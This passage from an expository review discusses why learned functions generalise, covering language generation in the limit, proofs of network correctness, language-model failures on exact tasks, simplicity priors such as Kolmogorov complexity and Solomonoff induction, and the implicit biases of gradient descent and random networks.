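The general case is harder because choosing the first candidate on the list that fits the data can fail. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that the learner gets stuck if that candidate contains the true language plus other strings, since no valid example will ever contradict it. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes how Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this. Their algorithm builds a chain of candidates that fit the data, each contained in the one before. After n examples, it takes its output from the last member of the chain among the first n candidates on the list. Once there are enough examples, the true language is in the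 chain and every later member lies inside it, so anything the algorithm produces is valid.

It may produce only a small part of the language, though. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that if the language is the positive integers, a learner can succeed by producing only powers of ten. The paper measures coverage by putting the strings in order of importance and taking the share of the first n that the learner produces before the adversary shows them, as n grows. The best share a deterministic algorithm can guarantee is 1/2, a bound Kleinberg and Fan Wei had already proved. An algorithm that makes random choices can guarantee 1 − 1/e, about 63%, against an adversary that doesn't react to its outputs.

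Fluent, valid output is weak evidence that a system has found the rule behind its examples, because a generator may never produce the cases that would show it has the wrong rule. If asked for pairs that satisfy the target rule, it could keep producing pairs whose left number is strictly greater, and these would be valid under both "at least" and "greater than". A learned function may be given any input, including (5, 5), where the two rules differ.

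### Proofs from the weights

A trained network is a fixed formula, so one could try to prove that it is correct instead of testing it on a sample of inputs. The simplest way is to run it on every possible input and check each answer. If the input is a pair of ten-digit binary numbers, this takes about a million runs. For a pair of 32-digit binary numbers, it takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ runs, or about 585 years at a billion runs a second.

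In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and worked out how the networks did it. In a transformer, *attention* sets how much each part of the input contributes to the output. These networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copied the number that received the most. A proof based on this explanation can skip most of the 16.8 million possible inputs, but it has to assume the worst case wherever the explanation is incomplete.

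| Proof | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Accuracy proved, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The main obstacle was small, patternless deviations in the weights. They hardly affect the network's actual answers, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up in the most harmful way. The networks weren't exact, so even the complete check proves only high average accuracy. An accuracy of 99.92% leaves about 13,000 wrong answers per network.

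Later researchers have used such proofs to grade explanations of networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls an explanation good if it yields a high guarantee from a short proof. It lists work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) alongside that of Gross.

Every such proof compares the network's output with a *specification*, a formal statement of the right output for each input. Gross and colleagues could specify the right output as "the largest of the four numbers". Someone could also prove that a network computes "at least" on all pairs, but the network would be correct only if it was supposed to compute "at least", and no analysis of the weights can determine whether it was.

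### Do language models fail at exact tasks?

György and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that even the most advanced AI systems "regularly and consistently falter on easily-solvable deductive reasoning tasks", and they blamed statistical learning. They granted that newer models often fix the reported errors, but said that people then find new ones of the same kind. The results of 2026 support their observation of these failures better than their claim that statistical learning is the cause.

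In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) proposes a measure that suits exact learning, the *zero-error horizon*, which is the largest problem size up to which a model gets every problem right. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 multiplied all pairs of numbers up to 126 correctly, but answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, when the correct answer is 10,414. It also said that the string 11000 contains an odd number of ones. The measure can distinguish between models with the same average accuracy. Two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family, both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but the smaller made its first error at 34 and the larger at 43. Sato's main tests required an immediate answer without written working or a calculator, so they are weak evidence of how these models perform in ordinary use.

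*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) does allow written reasoning. Its test gives a model a list of facts and if-then rules and asks whether a statement follows from them. Nearly all answers were right when the chain of rules was short. On chains longer than ten rules, most of the eight models did little better than chance, and at twenty rules GPT-5.5 was right 67% of the time. A standard interpreter decides even the largest cases in half a second. Some right answers came with wrong reasons. On the longest chains, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 statements but named the missing fact for only 34 of them.

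Part of this decline comes from the length of the text, which reached about 62,000 tokens, and a limit on answer length may also have contributed. But when Al-Negheimish and colleagues kept the text the same and varied only the chain, the accuracy of four open models fell from 86% to 68%. Even a small error rate makes long chains hard for any reasoner. If each step is right with probability 0.999 and errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps is right about 90% of the time.

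Other failures have been short-lived. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller et al., 2026) reports that three leading language models solved none of 200 very hard Sudoku puzzles in April 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of 50 such puzzles and GPT-6 Astra solved 68%. Many of the failures were missing answers rather than wrong ones.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that learning from examples is itself the obstacle. Davis and colleagues trained a network with only 800,000 weights on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles. The network repeatedly crosses out digits that can't go in a cell, guesses when it gets stuck and starts again if it detects a contradiction. In 1.27 million attempts it gave four wrong answers. György and colleagues got a similar result on simple logic problems by training a transformer to write out each step of the deduction. It solved all the test problems of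 the kind it was trained on and 99.9% of those generated in a different way.

Both networks learned from examples by gradient descent, on tasks that their designers had broken into small steps. György and colleagues recommend breaking tasks down this way, so the evidence fits their advice, but it shows neither that statistical training must fail nor that it achieves exactness. Davis and colleagues stress that they measured their network's reliability but did not prove it.

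A language model can also pass the problem to a calculator or a logic interpreter, which does not make such errors. György and colleagues reply that the model must still translate the problem correctly. They cite a system that correctly translated into formal language 76% of mathematical statements like those it was trained on, and 46% of others.

### Where no rule exists beyond the labels

Sudoku, Prolog and multiplication have rules that anyone can apply to a new case, but perception mostly does not. György and colleagues concede that nobody can demand correctness on all inputs when only the data define the solution, as in image and speech recognition. The worst-case error of a classifier for cars and bicycles is a maximum over every possible input, including borderline vehicles and grids of random pixels. If some of these inputs have no right label, the maximum is undefined. One could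 restrict the maximum to photographs whose labels people agree on, but someone would then have to specify which photographs qualify.

The opposite objection is that where a rule does exist, a programmer can write it down without learning it. György and colleagues answer that people state their problems in ordinary language, which no one has reduced to rules. This is a fair reason to use learning, but they also admit that problems in ordinary language are rarely fully specific, which brings back some of the trouble with perception. Their standard therefore applies to "well-formed" inputs, whose correct answers are well defined. In the nineteen-number case, the input 0 has a well-defined answer only once somebody has named the target.

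## The simplest function that fits

Most people would explain why f(0) should be 0 by saying that f1 is simpler than f2. This is an appeal to *Occam's razor*. By this standard, the simplest function that agrees with the data is the correct one, or at least the reasonable one. The standard needs no distribution over inputs, and it applies even where nobody has a rule to check against. But it does need a measure of simplicity, usually the length of a function's description.

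### Description length

The *description length* of a function is the number of bits (binary digits) needed to write it in a fixed code. Every function on the numbers 0 to 18 equals some polynomial modulo 19 of degree at most 18, so a code for these polynomials covers every such function. The code starts with the degree, written as a row of ones followed by a zero, so 10 means degree 1 and 1110 means degree 3. The coefficients follow, from the highest power down, each as a five-digit binary number. A polynomial of degree d takes 6(d + 1) bits.

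| Function | Polynomial, modulo 19 | Code | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 4 | 4 | 0 00100 | 6 |
| f1 | x | 10 00001 00000 | 12 |
| f2 | x³ + 15x² + 13x + 9 | 1110 00001 01111 01101 01001 | 24 |

We turn these lengths into a prior by giving a function with an n-bit description the weight 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of producing that description with n tosses of a fair coin. So f1 starts with 4,096 times the weight of f2. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities.

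| Examples seen | Constant 4 | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(4) = 4 | 71% | 1.1% | 0.0003% |
| and f(8) = 8 | 0 | 71% | 0.02% |
| and f(11) = 11 | 0 | 99.4% | 0.02% |

After one example, the learner gives the highest probability to the constant function, the simplest one that fits. After three, it gives f(0) = 0 a probability of 99.4% and f(0) = 9 about 0.03%. The code sets the odds between f1 and f2 at 4,096 to 1, and they stay the same in every row.

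In any code, there are fewer than 2⁶⁰ descriptions shorter than 60 bits. There are about 2⁸¹ functions on the nineteen numbers, so fewer than one function in a million can have a description that short. Choosing a different code can change which functions get the short descriptions, but it can't raise this limit.

### From formulas to programs

Polynomials are a poor general-purpose language for describing functions. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example f3(x) = 10⌊x/10⌋, which returns 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest. A programmer would write it in one short line, but as a polynomial modulo 19 it takes at least 66 bits, because it is zero at ten different inputs and so has degree ten or more.

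*Kolmogorov complexity* uses programs instead of formulas. Take a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any other computer's programs if it has a suitable interpreter. The complexity of a string s is the length of the shortest program that makes U print it:

K(s) = min { length of q : U(q) = s }.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, use K to make precise their claim that networks favour simple functions. No program can compute K for every string, because some short programs run for ever and there is no general method for identifying them.

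In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned the idea into a method of prediction. His method gives each sequence a weight, which is the probability that the machine's output begins with that sequence when its program is made of random bits. Every program whose output begins with the sequence adds to the weight, and a program of n bits adds 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs count for more. The method predicts the next item by comparing the total weights of the possible continuations. It applies to functions because a function's values, listed in the order they are revealed, form a sequence.

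*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a critical review, sets out what one can prove about mixtures of this kind. The results use the *log loss*, which is log₂(1/p) bits when a predictor gave probability p to what happened. The loss is zero if the predictor was certain of the right answer, and one bit if it gave that answer a probability of 1/2. If a predictor starts with weight w in the mixture, the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, on every sequence of any length. With the polynomial code, f1 has weight 2⁻¹². So if the target is f1, the learner's total loss is at most 12 bits, and it can give the right answer a probability of 1/2 or less at most twelve times.

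This is a theorem, and it assumes nothing about where the data come from. In 1963 Hilary Putnam found an obstacle to applying it to a mixture of all computable predictors. Given any computable predictor of binary sequences, we can build a sequence by working out the predictor's probabilities at each step and writing down a digit to which it gave 1/2 or less. This sequence is computable, so some program predicts it perfectly, while the original predictor loses at least one bit at every step. So no computable predictor can do nearly as well as every other computable predictor. Solomonoff's method does nearly as well as all of them, but it is not computable. We can approximate it by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but we can't know how close the approximation is.

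### A language that favours f2

We can change the code by describing each function by the polynomial we must add to f2 to get it, written in the same way as before. We get f2 by adding the constant 0, which takes 6 bits, and f1 by subtracting (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), a cubic that takes 24 bits. After the three examples, f2 has 99.99% of the weight, and the learner confidently predicts that f(0) = 9.

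The new code looks contrived, as "grue" does to people who grew up with "green", but it can represent the same functions as the old one.

Any preference among functions can be described as a preference for simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues write that "simplicity" appears to be "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have". Suppose a prior gives function f the weight ν(f). Then there is a code in which f takes log₂(1/ν(f)) bits, rounded up, so the functions with high weight are exactly those with short descriptions. Even a learner with no preference can be said to follow Occam's razor, under a code that uses 81 bits for every function. Using a universal machine to define simplicity does not remove this freedom when the amount of data is fixed. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a result of Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that one can choose the machine to spread Solomonoff's weights in any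 way over the sequences of a given length.

Counting a formula's adjustable numbers works even less well than counting its bits. The rule "positive if sin(ax) is positive" has one adjustable number, a, but an infinite VC dimension. Suppose the inputs are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and we want the labels negative, positive, negative. Setting a = 1011π works, because ax is then 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π, and the sine is negative just after an odd multiple of π and positive just after an even one. For positive, negative, positive, a = 101π works. The digits of a encode the labels, so a thousand inputs would require about a thousand digits. This increases the number of bits but leaves the number of parameters at one. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the example to argue that choosing a set of parameters is itself a choice of language, and that counting them has no special status as a measure of how flexible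 a family of functions is.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity have a standard reply. If U and V are two universal machines, then for every string s

|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the two machines but not on s. The proof takes a few lines. Some program makes V behave like U. Put this interpreter in front of any program for U, and V will print the same string. The description has become longer by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every string, and the same argument works in the other direction. For very long strings the constant hardly matters, so if a terabyte of data has a short description in one language, it has a fairly short one in all of them.

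An interpreter for a real programming language can easily take thousands of bits, which would be negligible next to a terabyte of data, but all nineteen values of a function carry only about 81 bits. Even the difference between our two polynomial codes, which is only one cubic, is enough to reverse the answer at x = 0. The second code gives f1 a weight of 2⁻²⁴, which in terms of log loss allows 24 bad predictions on a problem with only nineteen inputs.

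In practice, the learner with the second code would recover quickly. If somebody tells it that f(0) = 0, it rules out f2, and the shortest description that fits all four examples is the one for f1. Both learners then predict the same values. The theorem guarantees this kind of agreement, but here it comes only after somebody has supplied the value of f(0), which we wanted the learner to infer from the three examples.

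*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) examines the more general question of whether learners with different machines will converge as data accumulate. If a computable process generates the data, then with probability 1 their predictions approach its true probabilities. But this result concerns the uncomputable ideal, and Neth points out that computable approximations lose universal convergence. A defender of Solomonoff prediction must therefore choose between a method that nobody can follow and one that still depends on the choice of language. Sterkenburg adds that for any two such predictors there are particular sequences on which their predictions never converge. Convergence also assumes that computable processes generate our data, which he thinks is hard to evaluate.

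### Simple classes and simple functions

Statistical learning theory also has theorems that seem to favour simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that these theorems prove it is safer to use a simple *class* of functions, meaning one that can't fit many different labellings, but not that a simple function is more likely to be right than a complicated one.

Sterkenburg and colleagues find two norms in the classical theory. The first is to keep the class of functions simple, because uniform convergence gives a tighter guarantee for a simpler class. This is hard to follow when the learner knows too little about a problem to rule out most functions in advance.

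The second norm applies to a large class made up of smaller ones, and tells the learner to trade fit for simplicity. Vladimir Vapnik's rule of *structural risk minimisation* does this. List n classes in advance, from the least flexible to the most, and choose the function h that minimises

training error of h + εᵢ(m, δ/n),

where i is the first class that contains h, m is the number of examples, and εᵢ is the gap that uniform convergence allows for that class. Dividing δ by n pays for making n guarantees at once.

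Suppose that after 100 noisy spins of the wheel the candidates are the linear functions and the cubics, with δ = 0.05. The penalty is about 0.227 for a linear function and 0.284 for a cubic. If the best linear function gets 12 examples wrong and the best cubic gets 8 wrong, adding the error rates to the penalties gives 0.347 and 0.364, so the rule chooses the linear function. It would choose the cubic only if the cubic made at least six fewer errors.

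Both norms only guard against mistaking a good training score for a low true risk. They therefore hold for any distribution of examples, without assuming that the world is simple or that simple functions are more likely to be true, and they give no reason to favour f1. If the equally small class around f2 came first in the list, structural risk minimisation would pick f2 given the same three examples.

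Modern networks often follow neither norm. They can fit random labels, so their class is not simple, and they fit noisy training data perfectly, so they do not trade fit for simplicity. A popular explanation of their success is that training prefers the simplest of the functions that fit. Mikhail Belkin proposes choosing the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly, and calls this a very pure form of Occam's razor. Others define the simplest function as the one with the smallest weights or the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these are properties of individual functions, not of classes. They know of no theorem that links any such property to low error in the way that a class's low capacity is linked to a small gap between training error and true error.

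The compression bounds for language models link description length to error, but only relative to a code. They are an obvious candidate for the missing theorem, since each one limits the true risk of a single function. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only if the functions that fit happen to be short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the problem. This seems right, because the bounds work by relying on the fact that there are few short descriptions, and that is equally true in the language built around f2. The bounds don't show which code will contain a short function that fits.

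### Soft preferences

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, is more optimistic about simplicity. He recommends a very flexible class together with what he calls a *soft inductive bias*, which favours some functions without ruling out any. His main example fits a polynomial of high degree by minimising

misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. The penalty grows with the power, so the fit uses high powers only when the data call for them.

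If we treat the three pairs as points on an ordinary graph, without the modulus, and set γ = 10, the line f(x) = x has a penalty of 10. The cubic x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) expands to x³ − 23x² + 165x − 352, which has a penalty of about 450,000. Both fit the pairs perfectly, so we choose the line, which has the lower penalty. This doesn't rule out the cubic. If more examples lay on the cubic, the line's error would grow until it outweighed the cubic's larger penalty.

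Wilson compared polynomials of degree 2, polynomials of degree 15, and polynomials of degree 15 with a penalty of this type on problems of different complexity. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised model did at least as well as the others at every training set size. He reports similar results for symmetry. In Finzi and colleagues' work on *residual pathway priors*, networks with only a soft preference for rotational symmetry often did as well on symmetrical data as networks with the symmetry built in, and much better when the symmetry was only approximate.

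These results are a good argument for soft preferences over hard restrictions, since more data can't correct a wrong restriction. They don't settle which functions to prefer. One could just as well penalise each coefficient's distance from the corresponding coefficient of the cubic, which would give the cubic a penalty of zero. Wilson calls a flexible class with a preference for simple solutions "a provably useful recipe for good performance". The provable part is a compression bound. It is an empirical claim that training on real data will find a function that both fits and compresses well. One can check this by compressing the trained network, and it has held for many data sets.

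### Why simple functions might be the right ones

Simple functions may predict well because of some feature of the problems, even if no theorem proves that they do. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three suggestions for what that feature might be, without endorsing any of them.

The boldest reason offered for preferring simple functions is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning about physics, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws. He grants that we can't ultimately justify this principle, but argues that we need one like it to explain how induction works at all. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that the world's simplicity explains little here. Machine learning's success might be evidence that the world is simple, but that success is what we wanted to explain.

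Another suggestion is that people make their data simple. They decide what to measure, sort things into categories, and standardise the records, and regular patterns may survive this process better than irregular ones. Somebody who assembles photographs of cars and bicycles will tend to choose clear examples and leave out four-wheeled pedal vehicles. Researchers can investigate this by studying how a particular data set was made. The explanation works less well for text gathered from the internet, where people have done little more than collect what was already there.

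The most modest suggestion is to defend a particular bias for a particular kind of data instead of a general principle. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs have distinctive statistical regularities, including correlations that follow power laws, and that deep networks suit such data. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of a common kind of network is close to ideal for classifying images but a poor match for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. Such evidence counts against treating simplicity as a universal standard of correctness, because the best bias seems to vary with the task.

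All three suggestions must also account for the language used to describe a function. The same function can have small weights in one parametrisation and large ones in another, so an explanation of why functions with small weights should predict well must also explain why this parametrisation suits these data.

### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on language, and propose a different reason for favouring short programs. They ask which predictors a given observer could obtain, rather than which functions are simple. In their example, one can give someone the text of *Hamlet* by supplying the whole play, a compressed file, a one-line command that downloads it, or, if the recipient knows where to find a copy, just the words "Text of Hamlet". The last is short only because of what the recipient already has. The researchers call all of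 this background an *information vantage point*, and represent it by a universal computer U with access to a store of data q, which might hold every file on the observer's disks and a copy of the web. A predictor is *accessible* if a short program running on U with access to q can produce it.

Let M^q be Solomonoff's predictor with access to q, and let p be the code of a rival predictor. Their central theorem states that on any sequence x,

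loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x | q) + constant.

The quantity I(p : x | q) is the number of bits by which M^q's loss on x would fall if it could read p, the rival's code, as well as q. With access to p, M^q could imitate the rival, so its loss would be no higher than the rival's, up to a constant. The rival's lead over M^q is therefore at most I(p : x | q), up to the same constant.

For example, let x list all the values of f2. A rival with f2 written into it has no loss, while M^q may lose a couple of dozen bits before it catches up. On this account, the rival does better because it already contained part of the answer, not because it had a better method of learning. By a companion theorem, an engineer who writes r bits of new code can add, on average, at most about r bits of information about x that was not available from q.

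The guarantee is attractive mainly because it requires no assumption about the data, but it has limits. It applies to log loss. If we count wrong answers instead, there are sequences on which M^q gets every digit wrong, while one of "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such sequences arise naturally. The guarantee also allows unlimited computing time. Its constant depends on U, and would have to be tiny for the guarantee to be informative on a problem as small as ours. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that one can choose U to keep such constants small, and that the observer's preferred languages are in q anyway. Finally, the step from "no short program does better" to "nobody could do better" assumes that physical processes, including engineers, are computable.

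More importantly, the theorem compares predictors with one another, not with the truth. Ebtekar and colleagues say they can't be sure that M^q will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative will do much better. In the nineteen-number case, they point out that an ordinary program could settle on f1 after the first example, whereas nobody could have singled out f2 before seeing all three without putting equivalent information into the program. This asymmetry is real, but it depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who has read their paper can specify f2 very briefly, as "the second function in that example", and would have some reason to take it seriously on meeting the same three pairs again. It is therefore sensible for the verdict to depend on background knowledge, though this means that two people who know different things can reasonably give different answers for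 f(0).

Even a single predictor must choose how to use past experience. Suppose the past is a long run of zeros. If the predictor treats them as the start of the sequence it is predicting, it assigns almost all probability to the next digit being 0. If it treats them as background and starts afresh, it must still give 1 a substantial probability. The first approach is optimal for the total loss over a lifetime, and the second for the loss on each new task.

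Ebtekar and colleagues cite several results, which they call preliminary, as evidence that current AI systems come close to this ideal. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that a wide network with randomly chosen weights disproportionately often computes a function that a much narrower network could compute. Arthur Jacot showed that, under certain assumptions, a measure of the size of a network's weights is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that does the same job. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can in principle carry out very general computations. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs, and the networks then approximated Solomonoff's predictions on new sequences.

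The evidence is suggestive, but none of it establishes the conclusion. A narrow network is not the same as a short program, and Ebtekar and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the bias extends to all short programs or how practical training methods affect it. They also note that training on the output of random programs can't by itself explain success on new sequences, so some preference must have been present in the networks before training.

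## Which fitting function networks tend to learn

Gradient descent returns one of the functions that fit the training examples. If networks usually learn the same kind of function from the same kind of data, one could call a learned function reasonable when it is typical, meaning that most networks trained on those examples would give similar answers. Researchers can check by experiment whether a function is typical, but the result depends on how the networks were built and trained.

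### One example and two weights

Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its training set has one example, the input (1, 2) with the output 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit this example.

| Weights | Prediction at (1, 2) | Prediction at (1, 0) | Squared length of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| (3, 1) | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and its gradient is 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times (1, 2), so every step moves the weights parallel to the input. Starting from (0, 0), they can only reach multiples of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits is (1, 2). With a step size of 0.05, the weights pass through (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75), halving the remaining distance each time.

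The weights (1, 2) are also the smallest that fit. Every other solution has the form (1, 2) + t(2, −1) with t ≠ 0, and because these two vectors are at right angles, the solution's squared length is 5 + 5t². The loss has no term favouring small weights, so researchers call this preference an *implicit bias* of the algorithm. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review written for physicists, notes that gradient descent from the origin finds the solution with the smallest weights, or *minimum norm*, in linear regression generally.

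This result depends on details that the training set does not fix. If the weights start at (2, −1), they end at (3, 1), and the prediction at (1, 0) is 3. A method that uses only the sign of the gradient moves both weights equally, so from (0, 0) it ends near (5/3, 5/3) and predicts about 1.67. The result also depends on the units. Measuring the second feature in units twice as large turns the same example into (1, 1). Gradient descent from zero then reaches (2.5, 2.5) and predicts 2.5 at (1, 0), an input that is the same in both units.

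In the nineteen-number case, a model that predicts wx with a single weight w will learn w = 1, which gives f1. But programmers often give each possible input its own weight. The same algorithm, trained on the same three pairs, then changes only the weights for 4, 8 and 11 and leaves the other sixteen at zero, so it learns the lookup table.

### Double descent

In many modern models, adding weights first reduces the error on fresh examples, then increases it, then reduces it again. The error peaks when there are just enough weights to fit the training set perfectly. This pattern is called *double descent*. Statisticians used to expect only the first fall and then a rise, as the model began to fit noise. Minimum norm explains double descent in simple cases.

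Suppose the right answer is 1 for every s, but we have only two measurements: 1 at s = 0 and, by mistake, 1.2 at s = 0.1. A model with one weight can only return a constant, and the best constant is 1.1, so it predicts 1.1 at s = 1. A model with two weights can fit a sloping line. The only line through both measurements is 1 + 2s, which gives 3 at s = 1.

If we add a third feature, a narrow spike that equals 1 at s = 0.1 and 0 at the other two points, the slope w₂ and the spike's weight w₃ must satisfy 0.1w₂ + w₃ = 0.2. This equation again has many solutions. Gradient descent from zero converges to the smallest, which is proportional to (0.1, 1) and is about (0.02, 0.2).

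| Weights | Fits both measurements? | Prediction at s = 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | yes | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | yes | 1.02 | 0.02 |

With two weights, the only possible fit is a line that tilts steeply to pass through the mistaken measurement. Adding a third weight lets the spike account for nearly all of the mistake without affecting predictions elsewhere. But if the spike were only 0.01 high, it would need a large weight to have any effect. Gradient descent would then fit the measurement mostly by changing the slope and predict 2.98, so the third weight would hardly help.

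Lavie and colleagues show the same pattern on a larger scale by fitting noisy samples with the first p Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one member of each degree. One has to choose p carefully when there are fewer polynomials than samples, but any p much larger than the number of samples works well. In their usual form, the higher-degree polynomials are smaller on average, so gradient descent fits the overall shape with low degrees and uses high degrees mainly to fit the noise. Rescaling the polynomials changes the error when there are more of them than samples, but not when there are fewer, because then the best fit is unique.

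The minimum-norm explanation also applies to extremely wide networks under standard scaling. Their weights barely move during training, so they behave like linear models with fixed features. Practical networks often learn new features as they train. When they do, a minimum-norm calculation on the original features is at best a partial explanation of which function they learn.

### Functions from random weights

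A network's architecture can favour some functions before any training. Researchers can measure this by setting the weights at random many times and recording which function the network computes each time. The share of settings that give a function f is its prior probability, P(f). Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs allow 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸.

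In a sample of ten billion settings, some functions came up repeatedly. If the network had no preference, the sample would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), so the most common one turns up in roughly 1% of draws. If this pattern holds for all the functions, P(f) varies by some 39 orders of magnitude, although the sample could show only about the first ten.

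The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity by Lempel–Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns in a function's list of 128 outputs, and compared the results with a bound from information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is the estimated complexity of f, while a and b depend on the network but not on f. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a simple function may still be rare. The theory proves that a biased network will follow this pattern, but not that a network has any bias. The evidence of a strong bias comes from the sampling.

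*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) tests whether a bias in random networks is connected to how trained networks generalise, by changing the bias and keeping the rest of the set-up. Mingard, Rees and their co-authors used networks with ten layers of *tanh* units, which squeeze any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the starting weights are widely spread, each layer magnifies small differences between inputs, and random networks compute more complex functions. The researchers trained such networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64.

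Networks with a weight spread of 8 made clearly more errors on simple targets than those with a spread of 1. Both did badly on very complex targets. A third learner, which picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit, did no better than chance on any target.

At a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This bias was too weak to favour simple functions overall, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If a function's probability P(f) halves with each extra bit, a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If P(f) is instead proportional to 2^(−0.8K), where K is the complexity in bits, functions of 100 bits have 65,536 times as much total probability as functions of 20 bits, so a random network will probably be complex, much as it would be with no bias.

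Even the networks with a spread of 1 had a fault, though a different one. The function they learned most often was usually simpler than the target, and so incorrect.

Networks trained on small sets of images, either 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, showed a similar pattern. Their errors on new images increased with the spread of the starting weights and with the number of layers. The probabilities of whole functions could not be calculated for the larger networks, so the case for a common cause rests on the similarity of the results.

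In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) proves that infinitely deep tanh networks with widely spread weights start with equal weight on every function. A prior can also be too concentrated on the functions it weights most heavily, and the learner then fails to fit many targets.

He also studies a simplified network in which a function's simplicity is measured by the length of its formula in *disjunctive normal form*, a list of alternatives such as "x₁ and not x₃, or x₂ and x₅". This network can learn functions with short formulas but not long ones. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, is a rule that most people would call simple and can state in one sentence. But with seven inputs its formula needs 64 alternatives of seven terms each, so a network biased towards short formulas will have trouble finding it.

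### Guessing until the network fits

*Guess and check* is one way to measure how much gradient descent adds to any preference for simple functions that random networks already have. Researchers set all the weights at random, test the network on the training set, and repeat until a network makes no errors. The networks that pass show what is typical of weight settings that fit the data, without any bias from a training algorithm.

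The method is too slow except on tiny problems. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) points out that a random function with two possible labels fits n examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in 4.3 billion for 32 examples.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, compared networks found by guessing weights with networks trained by gradient descent. They used pairs of classes from image collections, with 2 to 32 training examples and a network of more than 10,000 weights. The guessed networks did about as well on new images as the trained ones. The paper proposed the *volume hypothesis*, that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy a far larger volume than those that don't. Gradient descent would then find functions that generalise well because most of the settings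 that fit produce them.

Teney and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, accept the experimental result but object to the emphasis on the loss. They could reproduce the result with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. They argue that random sampling works because nearly all weight settings of an ordinary network compute simple functions, so the ones that fit the training data are simple too.

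Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) provide a theoretical version, and Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) describe the reasoning in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. If a random guess computes the target with probability p, guess and check needs at most about 1/p guesses on average. It therefore chooses from about 1/p candidates, however many functions the network could represent, and the usual error bound for a finite class applies. For p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1,000 examples, that bound is about 7%. The result is useful only if p is not too small, so the architecture must already favour the target.

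Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with more careful starting weights and a normalised loss, and found that gradient descent did generalise better than guessing. Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a method from molecular physics to much larger training sets. They found that typical networks that fit the training data often did at least as well as carefully trained ones.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method flips a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations it has visited often, so that it reaches even very rare ones. They did this with 30, 300 and 600 training images from two datasets. The advantage of gradient descent over randomly chosen networks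 that fit the training data generally shrank as the training set grew.

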